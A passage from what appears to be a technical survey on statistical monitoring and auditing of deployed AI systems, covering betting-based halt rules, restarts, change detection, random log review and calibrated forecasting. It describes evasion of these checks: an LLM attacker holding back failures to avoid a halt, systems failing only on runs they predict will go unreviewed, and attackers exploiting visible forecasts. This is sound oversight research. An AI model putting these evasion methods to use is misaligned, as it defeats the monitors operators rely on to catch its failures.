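The proof starts from a limit on each account's growth. While the system is running, no account can have grown by a factor of H/α, because that account alone would have triggered the halt. One account's bets assume a failure rate almost equal to the rate observed so far. If the observed rate exceeds p0 by d after n runs, that account has grown by a factor of at least roughly e^(2nd²). So 2nd² is at most about ln(H/α), and the excess number of failures, nd, is at most about √(½n ln(H/α)). The term ε allows for the gap between the observed rate and the rate assumed by the nearest account.

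The excess therefore grows like the square root of the horizon, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the excess per run shrinks towards zero. A bet on a single suspected rate does not limit the excess in this way. The bet on 2% loses money in the long run whenever the true failure rate is below a/(a + b), which is about 1.44%. A system that fails independently on 1.3% of runs has at least a 59% chance of never being stopped, and it then accumulates about three excess failures per thousand runs for as long as it operates. Singh proves that a bet on any one suspected rate has this weakness. The attacker can exploit it by keeping the failure rate steady, without seeing the monitor.

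For a 1% claim and a million runs, the bet on 2% allows up to 4,440 failures above the claimed rate, the bet on 1.25% allows 1,218, and Singh's mixture allows about 480. Over 10,000 runs, the same kind of mixture has a cap of 145, which is worse than the 129 from two well-chosen accounts, because most of its money is bet on failure rates far above anything likely. The general formula gives an even looser cap of about 530, so an operator with rare failures should calculate the cap directly from the bets.

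Singh also computed the best possible attack on each monitor in a simulated robot task with a claimed rate of 22.5%. Over 100 runs, the attacker could expect 35.2 excess failures against a single bet on 88%, but only 13.7 against the mixture. Doubling the horizon to 200 runs reduced the excess per run under the mixture from 0.137 to 0.099.

### A live trial

Singh then tested the monitors on an AI agent doing simulated banking tasks, where a failure was a security violation such as an unauthorised transfer. Another language model controlled the attacks, with access to the exact halt rule and, before each task, to the current capital and the result of every earlier task. The claimed rate was 5% and the threshold was 20. Each of 48 trajectories contained up to 24 tasks, and Singh ran each monitor on the same task sequences.

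| | No monitor | Mixture | Single bet on 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations per trajectory | 12.00 | 3.81 | 4.71 |
| Trajectories stopped | 0 of 48 | 45 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Tasks executed per trajectory | 24.00 | 12.21 | 16.69 |
| Share of tasks attacked | 99% | 68% | 58% |

The mixture cut violations by 68%, but it also cut the work done by about half. If the attacker had kept causing violations at the unmonitored rate, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations. The rest of the reduction came from the attacker holding back to avoid a halt.

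The trial is weaker evidence that the mixture beats the single bet. Over 24 tasks, the bets cap violations at six for the mixture and seven for the single bet, so the two guarantees barely differ at this length. Singh calculates that a perfectly planned attack would average 5.62 violations against the mixture and 5.92 against the single bet. The larger gap in the trial is probably due to how this particular attacker played.

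Neither monitor helps much if the attack is brief. When Singh replayed both on recorded trajectories from four tasks, each reduced the average number of violations only from 2.00 to 1.56, because most violations occurred before the capital could reach 20.

No alarm sounded in 48 trajectories without attacks. However, none of the 1,152 tasks in those trajectories had a violation, and neither monitor can reach its threshold without one. A harder test would use a system that fails about as often as its developer claims. For the robot task, Singh calculates that the mixture would have a 3.3% chance of stopping a system that fails at exactly the claimed rate, below the permitted 5%.

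### Two guarantees with different conditions

With a halt threshold of 20, Ville's inequality limits the chance of stopping a sound system to 5%, and the arithmetic above caps the number of failures.

The limit on false alarms holds only if the claim is true of normal use, meaning that r_t stays at or below p0 when nobody is attacking. Suppose a developer claims 0.5% for a system that normally fails on 1% of runs. A monitor betting on 1% will stop the system after an average of 1,500 to 1,900 runs, even without an attacker, and this stop correctly refutes the claim.

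The cap doesn't need the claim to be true. It holds just as well for a system that fails half the time. It needs only true records, available before the next run, and a stop that works. (Late or false records break it.)

Because the guarantees differ in this way, an attacker can shut down the service by triggering the halt rule. Five forced failures at the start are enough to make a new monitor betting on 2% halt the service. The 5% limit doesn't prevent this, because the claim is false during the attack.

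Claiming a higher rate makes such shutdowns harder to cause, but it also gives attackers more room to add failures. If a system normally fails on 0.2% of runs and the developer claims 1%, an attacker can add about 80 failures in 10,000 runs before the failure rate reaches 1%. Singh counts this slack separately because it grows in proportion to the horizon and no choice of bets removes it.

### Restarting after a halt

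Few operators will switch a useful system off for ever. More often, they will look for the fault, repair it and start again with a capital of 1. The repaired system then gets a new allowance of failures. Adding up the caps for m periods of operation, with n runs in total, gives

total failures ≤ na/(a + b) + m(ln(1/α) + b)/(a + b).

Each restart adds at most about 5.2 failures if the monitor bets on a failure rate of 2%, and 14.3 if it bets on 1.25%. Over 10,000 runs, the 2% bet caps failures at 149 with no restarts and 165 with three, while the 1.25% bet caps them at 126 and 169. The 2% bet reacts faster, so it is the better choice for an operator who expects to restart several times.

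There is no useful cap on failures if the operator can restart the system without limit. A system that always fails would trigger a halt every five runs, and an operator who kept restarting it without repairing anything would see 10,000 failures in 10,000 runs. To keep a cap, the operator has to fix the maximum number of restarts in advance.

Restarting after a halt only slightly weakens the guarantee against false halts. If the claim is true, the chance of a false halt is at most 5%, and the chance of a second one as well, after restarting, is at most 5% of that, or 0.25%.

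Resetting the capital whenever the developer updates the system is more dangerous. If the capital has fallen to 0.1, resetting it to 1 adds money after losses, which Shafer's rules forbid. With 20 updates and a separate 5% risk of a false alarm after each, the chance of at least one could reach 64%.

In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) study this problem for services that retrieve documents and return a set of possible answers. A failure is a set that omits the correct answer. The operator may replace the model or the documents at any time, and each new version gets its own price, based on fresh test data. One valid approach divides the permitted 5% among the restarts, so each new period has a higher threshold. Dubey and Huo prove that the monitor can always do at least as well by carrying the accounts across updates instead of resetting them.

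In simulations of a service with an update every 100 queries and a failure rate four percentage points too high, the monitor that never reset detected the problem in 99.9% of runs, while two versions of the divided approach detected it in 0.6% and 4.5%. With only 100 queries between updates, a restarted account rarely had time to reach its threshold.

### Systems that start well and deteriorate

Carrying capital forward also carries forward the losses from a long clean record. After 9,500 clean runs, a monitor betting on 2% needs 144 straight failures for its capital to reach 20. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) reports the same weakness in monitors for control systems, where fixed bets lost their evidence during the many safe steps before an attack. Mixtures could also fail there, because accounts that had gained little diluted the winnings of the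 one that had detected the problem.

Staggered accounts help here too, as they did for auditors who had to search for a weakness. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) gives each new account a share of the starting capital, in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the money never runs out. A threshold of 20 still limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

For 10,000 runs, a simpler plan is to open ten equal accounts, one at the start of each block of 1,000 runs, each betting on 2%. The earliest possible halt then comes after eight straight failures instead of five, and the cap on total failures rises from 149 to at most 152. But no block of 1,000 runs can contain more than 22 failures, whereas with a single account the last block could contain almost all of the 149.

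Older change-detection methods add new money instead. The CUSUM procedure, from the 1950s, tops the capital up to 1 before a run if the capital has fallen below 1. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds a new unit before every run. With this extra money, the threshold no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) proves a weaker guarantee that, if the claim is true, the average number of runs before a false alarm is at least the threshold.

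The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure has put in n units by run n, and if the claim is true, its expected capital is at most that amount. Its capital is at least the threshold when the alarm sounds, so the average number of runs until the alarm must also be at least the threshold. The CUSUM capital is never larger than the Shiryaev–Roberts capital, so the same guarantee covers both. The proof still holds if the failure probabilities vary below the claimed rate, and if an adversary watches the record before choosing when the change happens.

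A threshold of 20 would guarantee only 20 runs between false alarms, so these procedures need much higher thresholds. The next table compares the methods when every account bets on a failure rate of 2% against a claimed rate of 1%.

| Monitor | Straight failures to halt at the start | Straight failures to halt after 9,500 clean runs | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account, threshold 20 | 5 | 144 | 5% chance of ever having one |
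| Ten accounts, threshold 20 | 8 | 15 | 5% chance of ever having one |
| CUSUM, threshold 10,000 | 14 | 14 | At least 10,000 runs on average |
| Shiryaev–Roberts, threshold 10,000 | 13 | 7 | At least 10,000 runs on average |

The new money weakens only the guarantee about false alarms. The CUSUM capital is always at least as large as the capital in an account opened with 1 at any earlier run, so the cap on failures applies to every stretch of the record. With a threshold of 10,000, there can be at most 15 failures in any 100 consecutive runs and at most 158 in all 10,000 runs.

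An average of 10,000 runs before a false alarm is a weak guarantee by itself. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that this guarantee allows false alarms to be concentrated near the start. For example, a monitor meets it by having a 50% chance of stopping the system on the first run and otherwise waiting for 20,000 runs. A CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts monitor will also eventually stop any system that keeps failing at the claimed rate, because an unlucky streak is bound to come. These procedures are therefore better suited to an operator who will pause and inspect the system than to one who will shut it down permanently.

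A threshold tuned to a planned length of use can allow too many false alarms if use runs longer. Dubey and Huo set thresholds for both older procedures for about a 5% chance of a false alarm over 5,000 queries. When they ran the same thresholds over 20,000 queries, the false-alarm rate rose to between 19% and 27%, compared with 3.6% for their betting monitor. The older procedures were better at detecting small changes, though they were given the new failure rate. When failures rose from 10% to 12.3%, they detected the change in at least 92% of simulations, compared with 60% for the betting monitor and 76% for the mixture that Dubey and Huo recommend.

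Some delay in detecting a real change is unavoidable. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) proves that, for large γ, a detector that averages at least γ runs before a false alarm can't have a delay much below ln γ divided by the best growth rate of the capital. A Shiryaev–Roberts-style mixture of bets attains this limit without knowing the new failure rate. For γ = 10,000 and a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 5%, the formula gives about 223 runs, during which the system would fail about 11 times.

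## Auditing logs when most failures go unseen

The monitors in the previous section require a record of whether each run failed before they bet on the next, which few operators can provide. Correct labels for a deployed model's outputs are often scarce and costly, as Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. A service may handle a million conversations while its reviewers read a few thousand. The auditor can't settle a bet on an unread conversation, and counting unread conversations as successes would hide most failures. The auditor can address this by choosing at random which runs to read.

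### A random draw from a fixed record

Suppose an operator has kept one log for each of 1,000,000 completed runs. An auditor draws 3,000 of them, giving every log the same chance, and finds no failures. As with the archived documents in the section on testing before release, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of all the logs are failures, even if attackers wrote every prompt.

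*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) treats the true amounts of a company's transactions as fixed and the auditor's sampling as the "only source of randomness".

In the betting game, Reality has now made all its moves before play begins. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show how to bet on such a fixed list. To test the claim that at least 1,000 of the million logs are failures, the auditor bets on success at each draw. The price of a failure ticket starts at 1,000/1,000,000 and rises slightly after each clean draw, because the same 1,000 failures would be among fewer remaining logs. If the auditor stakes all the capital on every draw, it passes 20 after 2,990 clean draws.

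Election auditors use the same kind of sampling to check a reported result against the ballots. The risk limit is the maximum permitted chance of confirming a wrong result. *RiLACS* (2021) explains that auditors who have confirmed a result can keep sampling for extra assurance without exceeding that limit.

An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of error can read far fewer logs. To be certain that no more than 0.1% of the logs were failures, the auditor would have to read 999,000 of them.

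### Failures that reviewers miss

Suppose reviewers would recognise only 80% of the failures in the logs. If they find no failures in a sample of 3,000 logs, they can conclude that fewer than 0.1% of all the logs are failures they would recognise. The bound on all failures, recognisable or not, is then 0.1%/0.8, or 0.125%.

The auditor also has to estimate the 80% catch rate, for example by planting known failures among the logs that reviewers read. If the reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted failures, the true catch rate could still be as low as 71%. Splitting the permitted 5% error equally between the catch-rate estimate and the main sample then gives a bound of about 0.17% on the failure rate.

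This assumes that planted failures are as easy to spot as real ones. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, warn against carrying an error rate from one set of cases to another. They cite an analysis of three AI judges that graded web-browsing agents. The judges recognised 84–88% of successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18–48% in the longest third. Those figures are for recognising success, but there is little reason to expect recognition of failure to be more stable. If an attacker finds a kind of failure that reviewers never recognise, a clean sample gives no bound on how often it occurs.

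Asking an AI judge several times and taking the majority answer may not help. Ameur and colleagues point out that this makes a judge more accurate on cases it usually gets right, but less accurate on cases it usually gets wrong. For example, if each answer independently has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of three answers is right only 35% of the time.

### Reading the suspicious logs first

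Auditors can favor logs that look suspicious, provided they correct for doing so. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) gives a small example in which reviewers checked an automatic scorer. For one model, they read all 23 outputs with exact matches, near matches or high overlap, and a random 20 of the remaining 61. Each of the 23 counts once, and each of the 20 counts 61/20 times, or about three, because the 20 represent all 61.

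In general, the auditor divides each result by the probability of selecting it, a method called inverse-probability weighting. Let r be the probability of drawing a particular log divided by its probability under uniform sampling. A failure scores 1/r and a success scores 0. A logged failure that is twice as likely to be drawn scores half as much, so the average score per draw is still the true share of failures.

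Now suppose an automatic grader flags 10,000 of the million logs, including 450 of the 500 failures. The auditor makes half the draws from the flagged logs and half from the rest, so r is 50 for a flagged log and about 0.505 for an unflagged one. A flagged failure scores 0.02, and an unflagged one scores 1.98.

This method works well for refuting a false claim. If the operator claims that at most 100 of the million logs are failures, the capital from a well-chosen constant bet on the scores reaches 20 after about 180 draws. Drawing every log with equal probability would take about 7,400 draws.

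This method is a poor way to show that failures are rare. To support a low rate, the auditor has to sell tickets that pay the score and be able to cover the highest possible score, which is 1/r for the log with the smallest r. For that r, an auditor testing a failure rate of p0 can sell at most 1/(1/r − p0) tickets per unit of capital. The next table applies this limit to the claim that at least 0.1% of logs are failures, when the auditor draws with replacement.

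| Smallest r for any log | Score if that log is a failure | Most tickets sold per unit of capital | Clean draws needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2,995 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.50 | 5,990 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 0.10 | 29,956 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 0.01 | 299,572 |

Hsu and Shekhar encountered this limit when choosing benchmark questions. A buyer of failure tickets doesn't face it, because no score can be below zero.

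A grader's flags don't make a clean result much stronger, because almost all the logs where failures could remain undiscovered are among the 990,000 it didn't flag. Even if reviewers draw 1,500 of those logs and find no failures, nearly 2,000 failures could remain in the unflagged group. An auditor who wants a low upper bound therefore has to spend most of the reviewers' time on unflagged logs.

### Using a grader without trusting it

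The auditor can also use the grader's predictions in the score itself, just as a tester can use guesses about benchmark questions. Suppose the auditor decides at random whether to review each log, with probability π. Let g be the grader's predicted probability that the run failed, and y the reviewer's verdict. The log's score is

g if the auditor does not review it, and g + (y − g)/π if the auditor does.

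The average score is again the true value, y, whatever the grader predicted. The table shows this for a log that is a failure and has a 10% chance of review.

| Grader's prediction g | Score without review (90%) | Score with review (10%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1 |

A better prediction brings the two possible scores closer together, so the auditor needs fewer reviews for the same precision. The grader must make its prediction before seeing the verdict.

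Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, use this kind of score with several AI judges and learn which items to review as they go. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of AI models, they needed about 870 human labels to estimate an average with an interval of width 0.10, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. Their method estimates the average human label, so the result includes any mistakes the humans make.

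Trusting the grader can do harm that far outweighs this saving. Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents whose runs differed in ways that affected an AI judge's accuracy. When they corrected the judge's scores with a single pair of error rates, the estimated success rate was off by up to 24.5 percentage points, and none of the 250 repetitions ranked the four agents correctly. With random human review, the largest average error was below 0.3 percentage points.

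When the auditor looked at the results after each of 3,000 runs, conventional 95% intervals contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of simulations. A confidence sequence built from bets did so in 99.5%, although its intervals were wider.

Such a confidence sequence assumes that the success rate stays the same. Zhang and colleagues instead track the running average of a rate that may change in any way. At each step they combine a few human labels with a larger number of automatic ones. Their limit on false alarms holds however poor the automatic labels are, provided the human-labelled cases are a random sample of that step's traffic.

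*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes software that does something similar with batches of production traffic, such as weekly ones. Its guarantee is only approximate, because it depends on each batch having enough human labels for the estimate to follow a bell curve. This is a problem when failures are rare. A batch of 100 labels from a system that fails on 0.1% of runs will contain no failures about 90% of the time.

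The saving in human labels is also limited when the grader is no better than the system it grades. Zhou and colleagues, in their work on model updates, cite a result that correcting such a grader with a uniform random sample can save at most half of the labels. The saving may be smaller still for rare failures. If the grader predicts 0 for every log that looks fine, those logs get the same scores as they would without a grader.

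### The same argument in physics

Physicists have used this kind of randomisation for years in experiments that test Bell's theorem. In each trial, two devices too far apart to communicate each receive one of two settings and return +1 or −1. The hypothesis being tested, local realism, implies that each device's outputs for both settings are fixed in advance and do not depend on the other device's setting.

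The first device's answers are X1 and X2, and the second's are Y1 and Y2. A trial is a win if the answers match when the settings call for X1 and Y2, or if they differ for any of the other three pairs. No set of answers wins for all four pairs. If X1 differs from Y1, Y1 from X2, and X2 from Y2, then X1 must differ from Y2, because each answer has only two possible values. At most three of the four pairs can win, so if fair coin tosses choose the settings, the chance of a win is at most 75%.

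The experimenter can therefore act as Skeptic and buy tickets on a win at 0.75. Quantum mechanics allows a win rate of about 85.4%. With ideal equipment, the best constant bet would raise Skeptic's capital to 20 after about 93 trials.

The devices may keep a memory of every earlier trial and change their behaviour in any way, since the coin tosses are new each time. Gill (2002), in *Accardi contra Bell (cum mundi)*, used this fact to draw up a public bet with Luigi Accardi, who claimed that ordinary computers on a network could violate Bell's limit. Experimenters used a refined version of the result in four well-known Bell tests in 2015, as Gill (2021) recounts in *Comment on "Quantum correlations are weaved by the spinors of the Euclidean primitives"*. *Performance of Test Supermartingale Confidence Intervals for the Success Probability* (2017) calls this way of analysing Bell tests "memory-robust"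 and uses processes of the same kind as Skeptic's capital.

An auditor's choice of logs plays the same role as the experimenter's choice of settings. The AI system may behave in any way, as long as it can't anticipate the choice. The auditor has an advantage because unread logs certainly exist and someone could go back and read them, whereas the physicists are testing whether the devices have answers to the settings that nobody chose.

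Nomura, Yamagata and Fujiwara (2026), in *A game-theoretic probability approach to loopholes in CHSH experiments*, put Bell tests into Shafer and Vovk's game without assuming that the settings are random. Nature, their name for Reality, can move after seeing the settings. The experimenter has two capital processes, one of which grows without limit unless the results match the quantum predictions, and the other unless Nature's prepared answers are unrelated to the settings in the long run. Nature can't meet both conditions, so at least one process must grow without limit.

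This theorem cannot replace an auditor's random draw. It gives no bound after a finite number of trials, and the second process uses all four prepared answers, including the two that the experimenter never measures. An auditor's equivalent would be checking that read and unread logs have the same failure rate, which would mean reading all of them.

The second process is also flawed as evidence because its growth on each trial depends on frequencies that already include that trial, so it isn't a bet placed in advance. It can grow even when the answers are unrelated to the settings. Suppose two pairs of settings and two sets of answers occur equally often in all four combinations. The formula of Nomura and colleagues then gives a capital of 1.5 after four trials, about 2.6 after 16, and more than 20 after about 1,000. A capital of 20 in this process is therefore not the kind of evidence that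 Ville's inequality provides.

### Keeping the draw secret and the record whole

The auditor's argument fails if the system can predict which runs reviewers will read. If they read every hundredth run, the system can fail on all the others and still appear perfect. Nomura and colleagues describe another game, in which Nature chooses its hidden state after learning one device's setting and result, and can then reproduce the quantum predictions without any quantum effects.

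Reviews that are only partly predictable can also make the bound too low. Suppose the auditor intends to review each run with probability 1%, but the real probability falls to 0.5% at night. If a system fails only at night, the auditor will detect half as many failures as the weights assume, and would have to double the bound. *Event-Ready Bell Test Using Entangled Atoms Simultaneously Closing Detection and Locality Loopholes* (2016) makes a similar adjustment in physics, raising the limit that local realism must obey when the measurement settings are partly predictable.

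The simplest precaution is to draw the sample after the runs are over. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* drew its sample using a random-number generator with the seed 2026, so others can reproduce it. This is safe if the outputs already exist and nobody can alter them, but a system that knew the seed beforehand could work out which outputs would be sampled and get those right.

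An auditor can also check a draw afterwards. *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) does this with the settings recorded in two experiments. For logs, the auditor can compare the sample with the whole record by date, language and length. This comparison can reveal a faulty draw, but it can't prove that the draw was secret.

The record must also be complete. If 1,000 of 1,001,000 runs left no log, all 1,000 could have been failures, and the bound of 0.1% becomes about 0.2%. Gill (2012), in *Statistics, Causality and Bell's Theorem*, links loopholes in Bell experiments to similar problems with missing and selected data. An operator can make later changes detectable by publishing a cryptographic hash of the logs (a short code that changes if anyone edits them) before the auditor draws the sample. But the auditor cannot tell from the hash whether the operator left out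 some runs before computing it.

Logs that the auditor draws but can't score cause the same problem. In the leaderboard audit, at least one reviewer found two outputs per model undecidable, and the reviewers left these out of one calculation. An auditor who needs an upper bound should count such logs as failures at full weight.

Even if the sample is drawn perfectly, the result covers only logged runs, and only failures that a reviewer could recognise from a log.

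### Reviewing at random while the system runs

An operator can also review runs at random as they finish and stop the system when a review finds a failure. Suppose each run has a 1% chance of immediate review, and the system cannot predict which runs the operator will choose. Each failure then has a 1% chance of stopping the system, whatever happened before. The chance that 299 failures all escape review is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. With 95% confidence, the system will therefore fail at most 299 times before it stops, even if an attacker chooses every prompt. If reviewers catch only 80% of the failures they read, the limit becomes 373. (Slow reviews would allow more.)

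This rule would also stop a system that meets a claimed failure rate of 0.1%, after about 100,000 runs on average. A more tolerant monitor can use the bets from the previous section and bet only on the runs it reviews. The 5% limit on false alarms still holds, but the monitor reacts much more slowly. For example, a monitor betting on a 2% failure rate needs five reviewed failures to stop the system. If 1% of runs are reviewed and an attacker makes every run fail, about 500 failures will occur, on average, before the monitor stops the system.

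## Forecasting failures when any sequence is possible

The bets so far have mostly tested a single claimed failure rate for all runs. A developer could instead announce a separate failure probability for each run, such as 0.1% for a request to translate a menu and 20% for a long prompt that resembles known attacks. Users could then take more care with the riskier runs. The forecasts are calibrated if runs with similar forecasts fail at about the forecast rate. For example, about one in five of the runs forecast at 20% should fail.

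A forecaster who knows nothing about the system can stay calibrated, in a slightly weakened sense, on every sequence of outcomes, even when an attacker reads each forecast before acting. This makes the forecasts robust, but it also makes a calibrated record weaker evidence than it looks.

### A price at which Skeptic cannot gain

In the usual game, Forecaster names a price and Skeptic then decides how many tickets to buy. Vovk and colleagues have Skeptic move first. Before each run, Skeptic announces a rule S(p), the number of tickets Skeptic will buy at each possible price p, with negative numbers for sales. Forecaster sees the rule and picks a price. Reality still moves last and sees everything. Skeptic's gain on the run is S(p)(y − p), where y is the outcome.

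**Theorem.** If S is a continuous function of p on every run, Forecaster can choose prices so that Skeptic's capital never increases, whatever Reality does.

Continuity means that a tiny change in the price makes only a tiny change in the number of tickets. The number can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero, so it is either positive at every price, negative at every price, or zero at some price.

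- **S(p) is zero at some price.** Forecaster announces that price. Skeptic makes no bet and gains nothing.
- **S(p) is positive at every price.** Forecaster announces 1. Skeptic pays 1 each for tickets that never pay more than 1.
- **S(p) is negative at every price.** Forecaster announces 0. Skeptic gives tickets away for nothing and may have to pay out on them.

Skeptic can't gain in any of these cases, which completes the proof. The proof requires no assumptions about Reality, and it holds even if Skeptic changes the rule before every run.

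Forecaster can find the zero by repeatedly halving the price range. If Skeptic would buy at the midpoint, Forecaster keeps the upper half, and otherwise the lower half. Ten halvings narrow the range to less than 0.1 percentage points.

For example, suppose that 3 of 10 earlier runs priced at 10% failed, two more than expected, and that 1 of 10 runs priced at 30% failed, two fewer than expected. Skeptic therefore plans to buy near 10% and sell near 30%, in amounts that shrink at the same rate with distance from each price. Combining these plans, Skeptic would buy at any price below 20% and sell at any price above it. Forecaster tries 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 18.75%, and soon gets close to 20%, where Skeptic's planned purchases and sales cancel out.

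The algorithm of Vovk and colleagues works much the same way. For each candidate forecast, it adds up the errors of past forecasts, giving more weight to forecasts close to the candidate, and it picks a candidate for which the weighted errors cancel. In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart (2021) suggest calling this "backcasting", because the forecaster only corrects the past record and predicts nothing.

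Vovk's *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* gives explicit limits on the errors of one such algorithm. Suppose the algorithm forecasts a million runs, giving 100,000 of them a failure probability of about 2% and the rest about 0.1%. About 2,000 of the 100,000 runs should fail. By Vovk's formula, the actual number is within about 870 of that on every sequence, so between about 1.1% and 2.9% of these runs fail. This range is wide for a guarantee about rare failures, but it holds even if attackers see every forecast.

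Vovk and colleagues also tried their algorithm on 1,000 simulated fair coin tosses followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. Its forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. Laplace's rule, which gives every past outcome equal weight, would still forecast about 25% after the last zero. When the ones began, the algorithm's forecasts rose but paused around 50%, which would have been the right forecast if the coin tosses had resumed.

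### When Reality does the opposite

The statistician Philip Dawid gave a counterexample in 1985. Reality makes the run fail whenever the forecast probability of failure is below 50% and lets it succeed otherwise, so no fixed rule for turning the record into a forecast can be calibrated. An attacker who reads the forecasts and has a prompt that always works could do this.

Skeptic can get rich by staking everything on failure when the price is below 50% and on success otherwise. This at least doubles Skeptic's capital on every run, so the capital passes 20 after five runs. The theorem doesn't apply because Skeptic's stake jumps from buying to selling at 50% and is never zero.

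The counterexample can be avoided by allowing only tests that are continuous in the forecast. Skeptic must then move gradually from buying to selling, so the bet is zero at some price. The algorithm's forecasts against Dawid's Reality move ever closer to 50%, with some slightly below and some slightly above. The runs with forecasts just below 50% all fail and those with forecasts just above all succeed, but an observer who reads forecasts to a fixed number of decimal places eventually can't tell the two groups apart.

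Foster and Hart argue that a decision-maker loses little by relying on this weaker form of calibration. Someone who acts when the forecast exceeds a cutoff is almost indifferent between acting and not acting when the forecast is very close to it, so their response can change gradually there. But with a sharp cutoff, every allowed run can fail even though the forecasts are calibrated. Suppose an operator allows only runs with forecasts below 1%, and Reality makes exactly those runs fail. The forecasts settle close to 1% and remain calibrated to any fixed precision. The operator can prevent this by blocking runs at random, with a probability that rises smoothly as the forecast passes 1%.

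Forecaster can instead choose the forecast at random. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who does this can be calibrated with probability one on every sequence. Reality may know the odds of each forecast, but must choose the outcome before seeing which one Forecaster draws.

Foster and Hart give a simple method for forecasts in steps of, say, ten percentage points. For each possible forecast, the forecaster counts how many more failures have occurred than expected. If this excess is zero for some forecast, the forecaster uses that one. Otherwise, some forecast must have had too many failures and the next one up too few, because failures can't fall short of a 0% forecast or exceed a 100% one.

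Suppose 6 of 10 runs forecast at 40% failed, which is two too many, and 4 of 10 forecast at 50% failed, which is one too few. The forecaster announces 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, in inverse proportion to the errors. If the next run fails, the result may add to the excess at 40% or reduce the shortfall at 50%. A success has the opposite effects. Either way, the expected harm and benefit to the record nearly cancel, and they cancel more closely when the steps between possible forecasts are smaller.

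Forecaster needs very little randomness. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, shows that when a run can only fail or succeed, Forecaster can randomize between just two forecasts, as close together as desired. The proof smooths Skeptic's bets to make them continuous, then applies the same kind of argument as before. But V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, proves that if the gap between forecasts never falls below some fixed size, Reality can keep them from becoming fully calibrated and Skeptic can become infinitely rich. With gaps of ten percentage points, Reality can repeatedly push the total error of the forecasts on one side of 50% to at least 2.5% of the number of runs.

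| | Continuous tests | Random forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| What Reality may see before choosing the outcome | The forecast itself | Only the odds of each forecast |
| Bets that Forecaster can withstand | Those that change gradually with the forecast | Also those that jump |
| Strength of the guarantee | Certain on every sequence | Depends on the forecaster's random draws |

If the system shows its forecasts to users, or refuses to answer when the forecast is high, an attacker can learn the result of the draw before acting. Dawid's strategy then works again, and the developer can rely only on the guarantee for continuous tests.

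### How little calibration can mean

Calibration is useful because people can act on forecasts without knowing how the forecaster made them. An operator who tolerates a 1% risk and another who tolerates 10% can use the same forecasts. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old sales model was not calibrated, so the team that ordered stock had learned to buy more than its forecasts indicated. When the retailer switched to a calibrated and much more accurate model, it lost money until the team stopped ordering extra.

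But some kinds of agreement between forecasts and outcomes are very easy to produce. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, consider a forecaster whose only aim is to make the forecasts add up to the number of failures. Let E be the failures so far minus the sum of the forecasts so far. The next run changes E² by

2E(y − p) + (y − p)².

The forecaster can't control the outcome y, but can stop the first term from being positive by announcing 1 when E is positive and 0 otherwise. When E is zero, any forecast would work.

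This method forecasts 0 for the first run, then repeats the previous outcome. The forecasts for runs 2 to n are the outcomes of runs 1 to n − 1, so the sum of the forecasts differs from the number of failures only by the outcome of run n. For any sequence, the total is off by at most one. The table shows how the method does on a system that fails every second run.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
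|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The forecasts and the failures both total 3, but every forecast is wrong. If the pattern started with a success, the first forecast would be right and all the others wrong.

A calibration test would catch this forecaster, since all the runs with a forecast of 0 failed, but not one who announces 50% every time, because half of those runs do fail. Vovk uses this sequence to show that calibration is necessary for good forecasting but far from sufficient. Constant 50% forecasts lack resolution, which means they don't distinguish between cases that the available data could separate. A Skeptic who noticed the pattern could double their capital on every run by betting against these forecasts.

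Forecasters can improve resolution by also checking their errors on similar prompts. The algorithms of Vovk and colleagues do this by weighting each past error by how close its forecast and data are to the present ones. The forecasts then agree with the outcomes among similar prompts as well as among similar forecasts, provided there have been enough of both. Someone still has to decide which prompts count as similar, and a new kind of attack may have no close precedent.

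A forecaster who knows the probabilities can also hide information without losing calibration. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) gives an example in which each day's weather has an 80% chance of being the same as the day before. It compares three sets of rain forecasts over the same ten days.

| Forecaster | Forecasts used | Rain after the higher forecast | Rain after the lower forecast | Passes a calibration test |
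|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 80% and 20% | 4 of 5 days | 1 of 5 days | Yes |
| Blended | 60% and 40% | 3 of 5 days | 2 of 5 days | Yes |
| Extreme | 100% and 0% | 4 of 5 days | 1 of 5 days | No |

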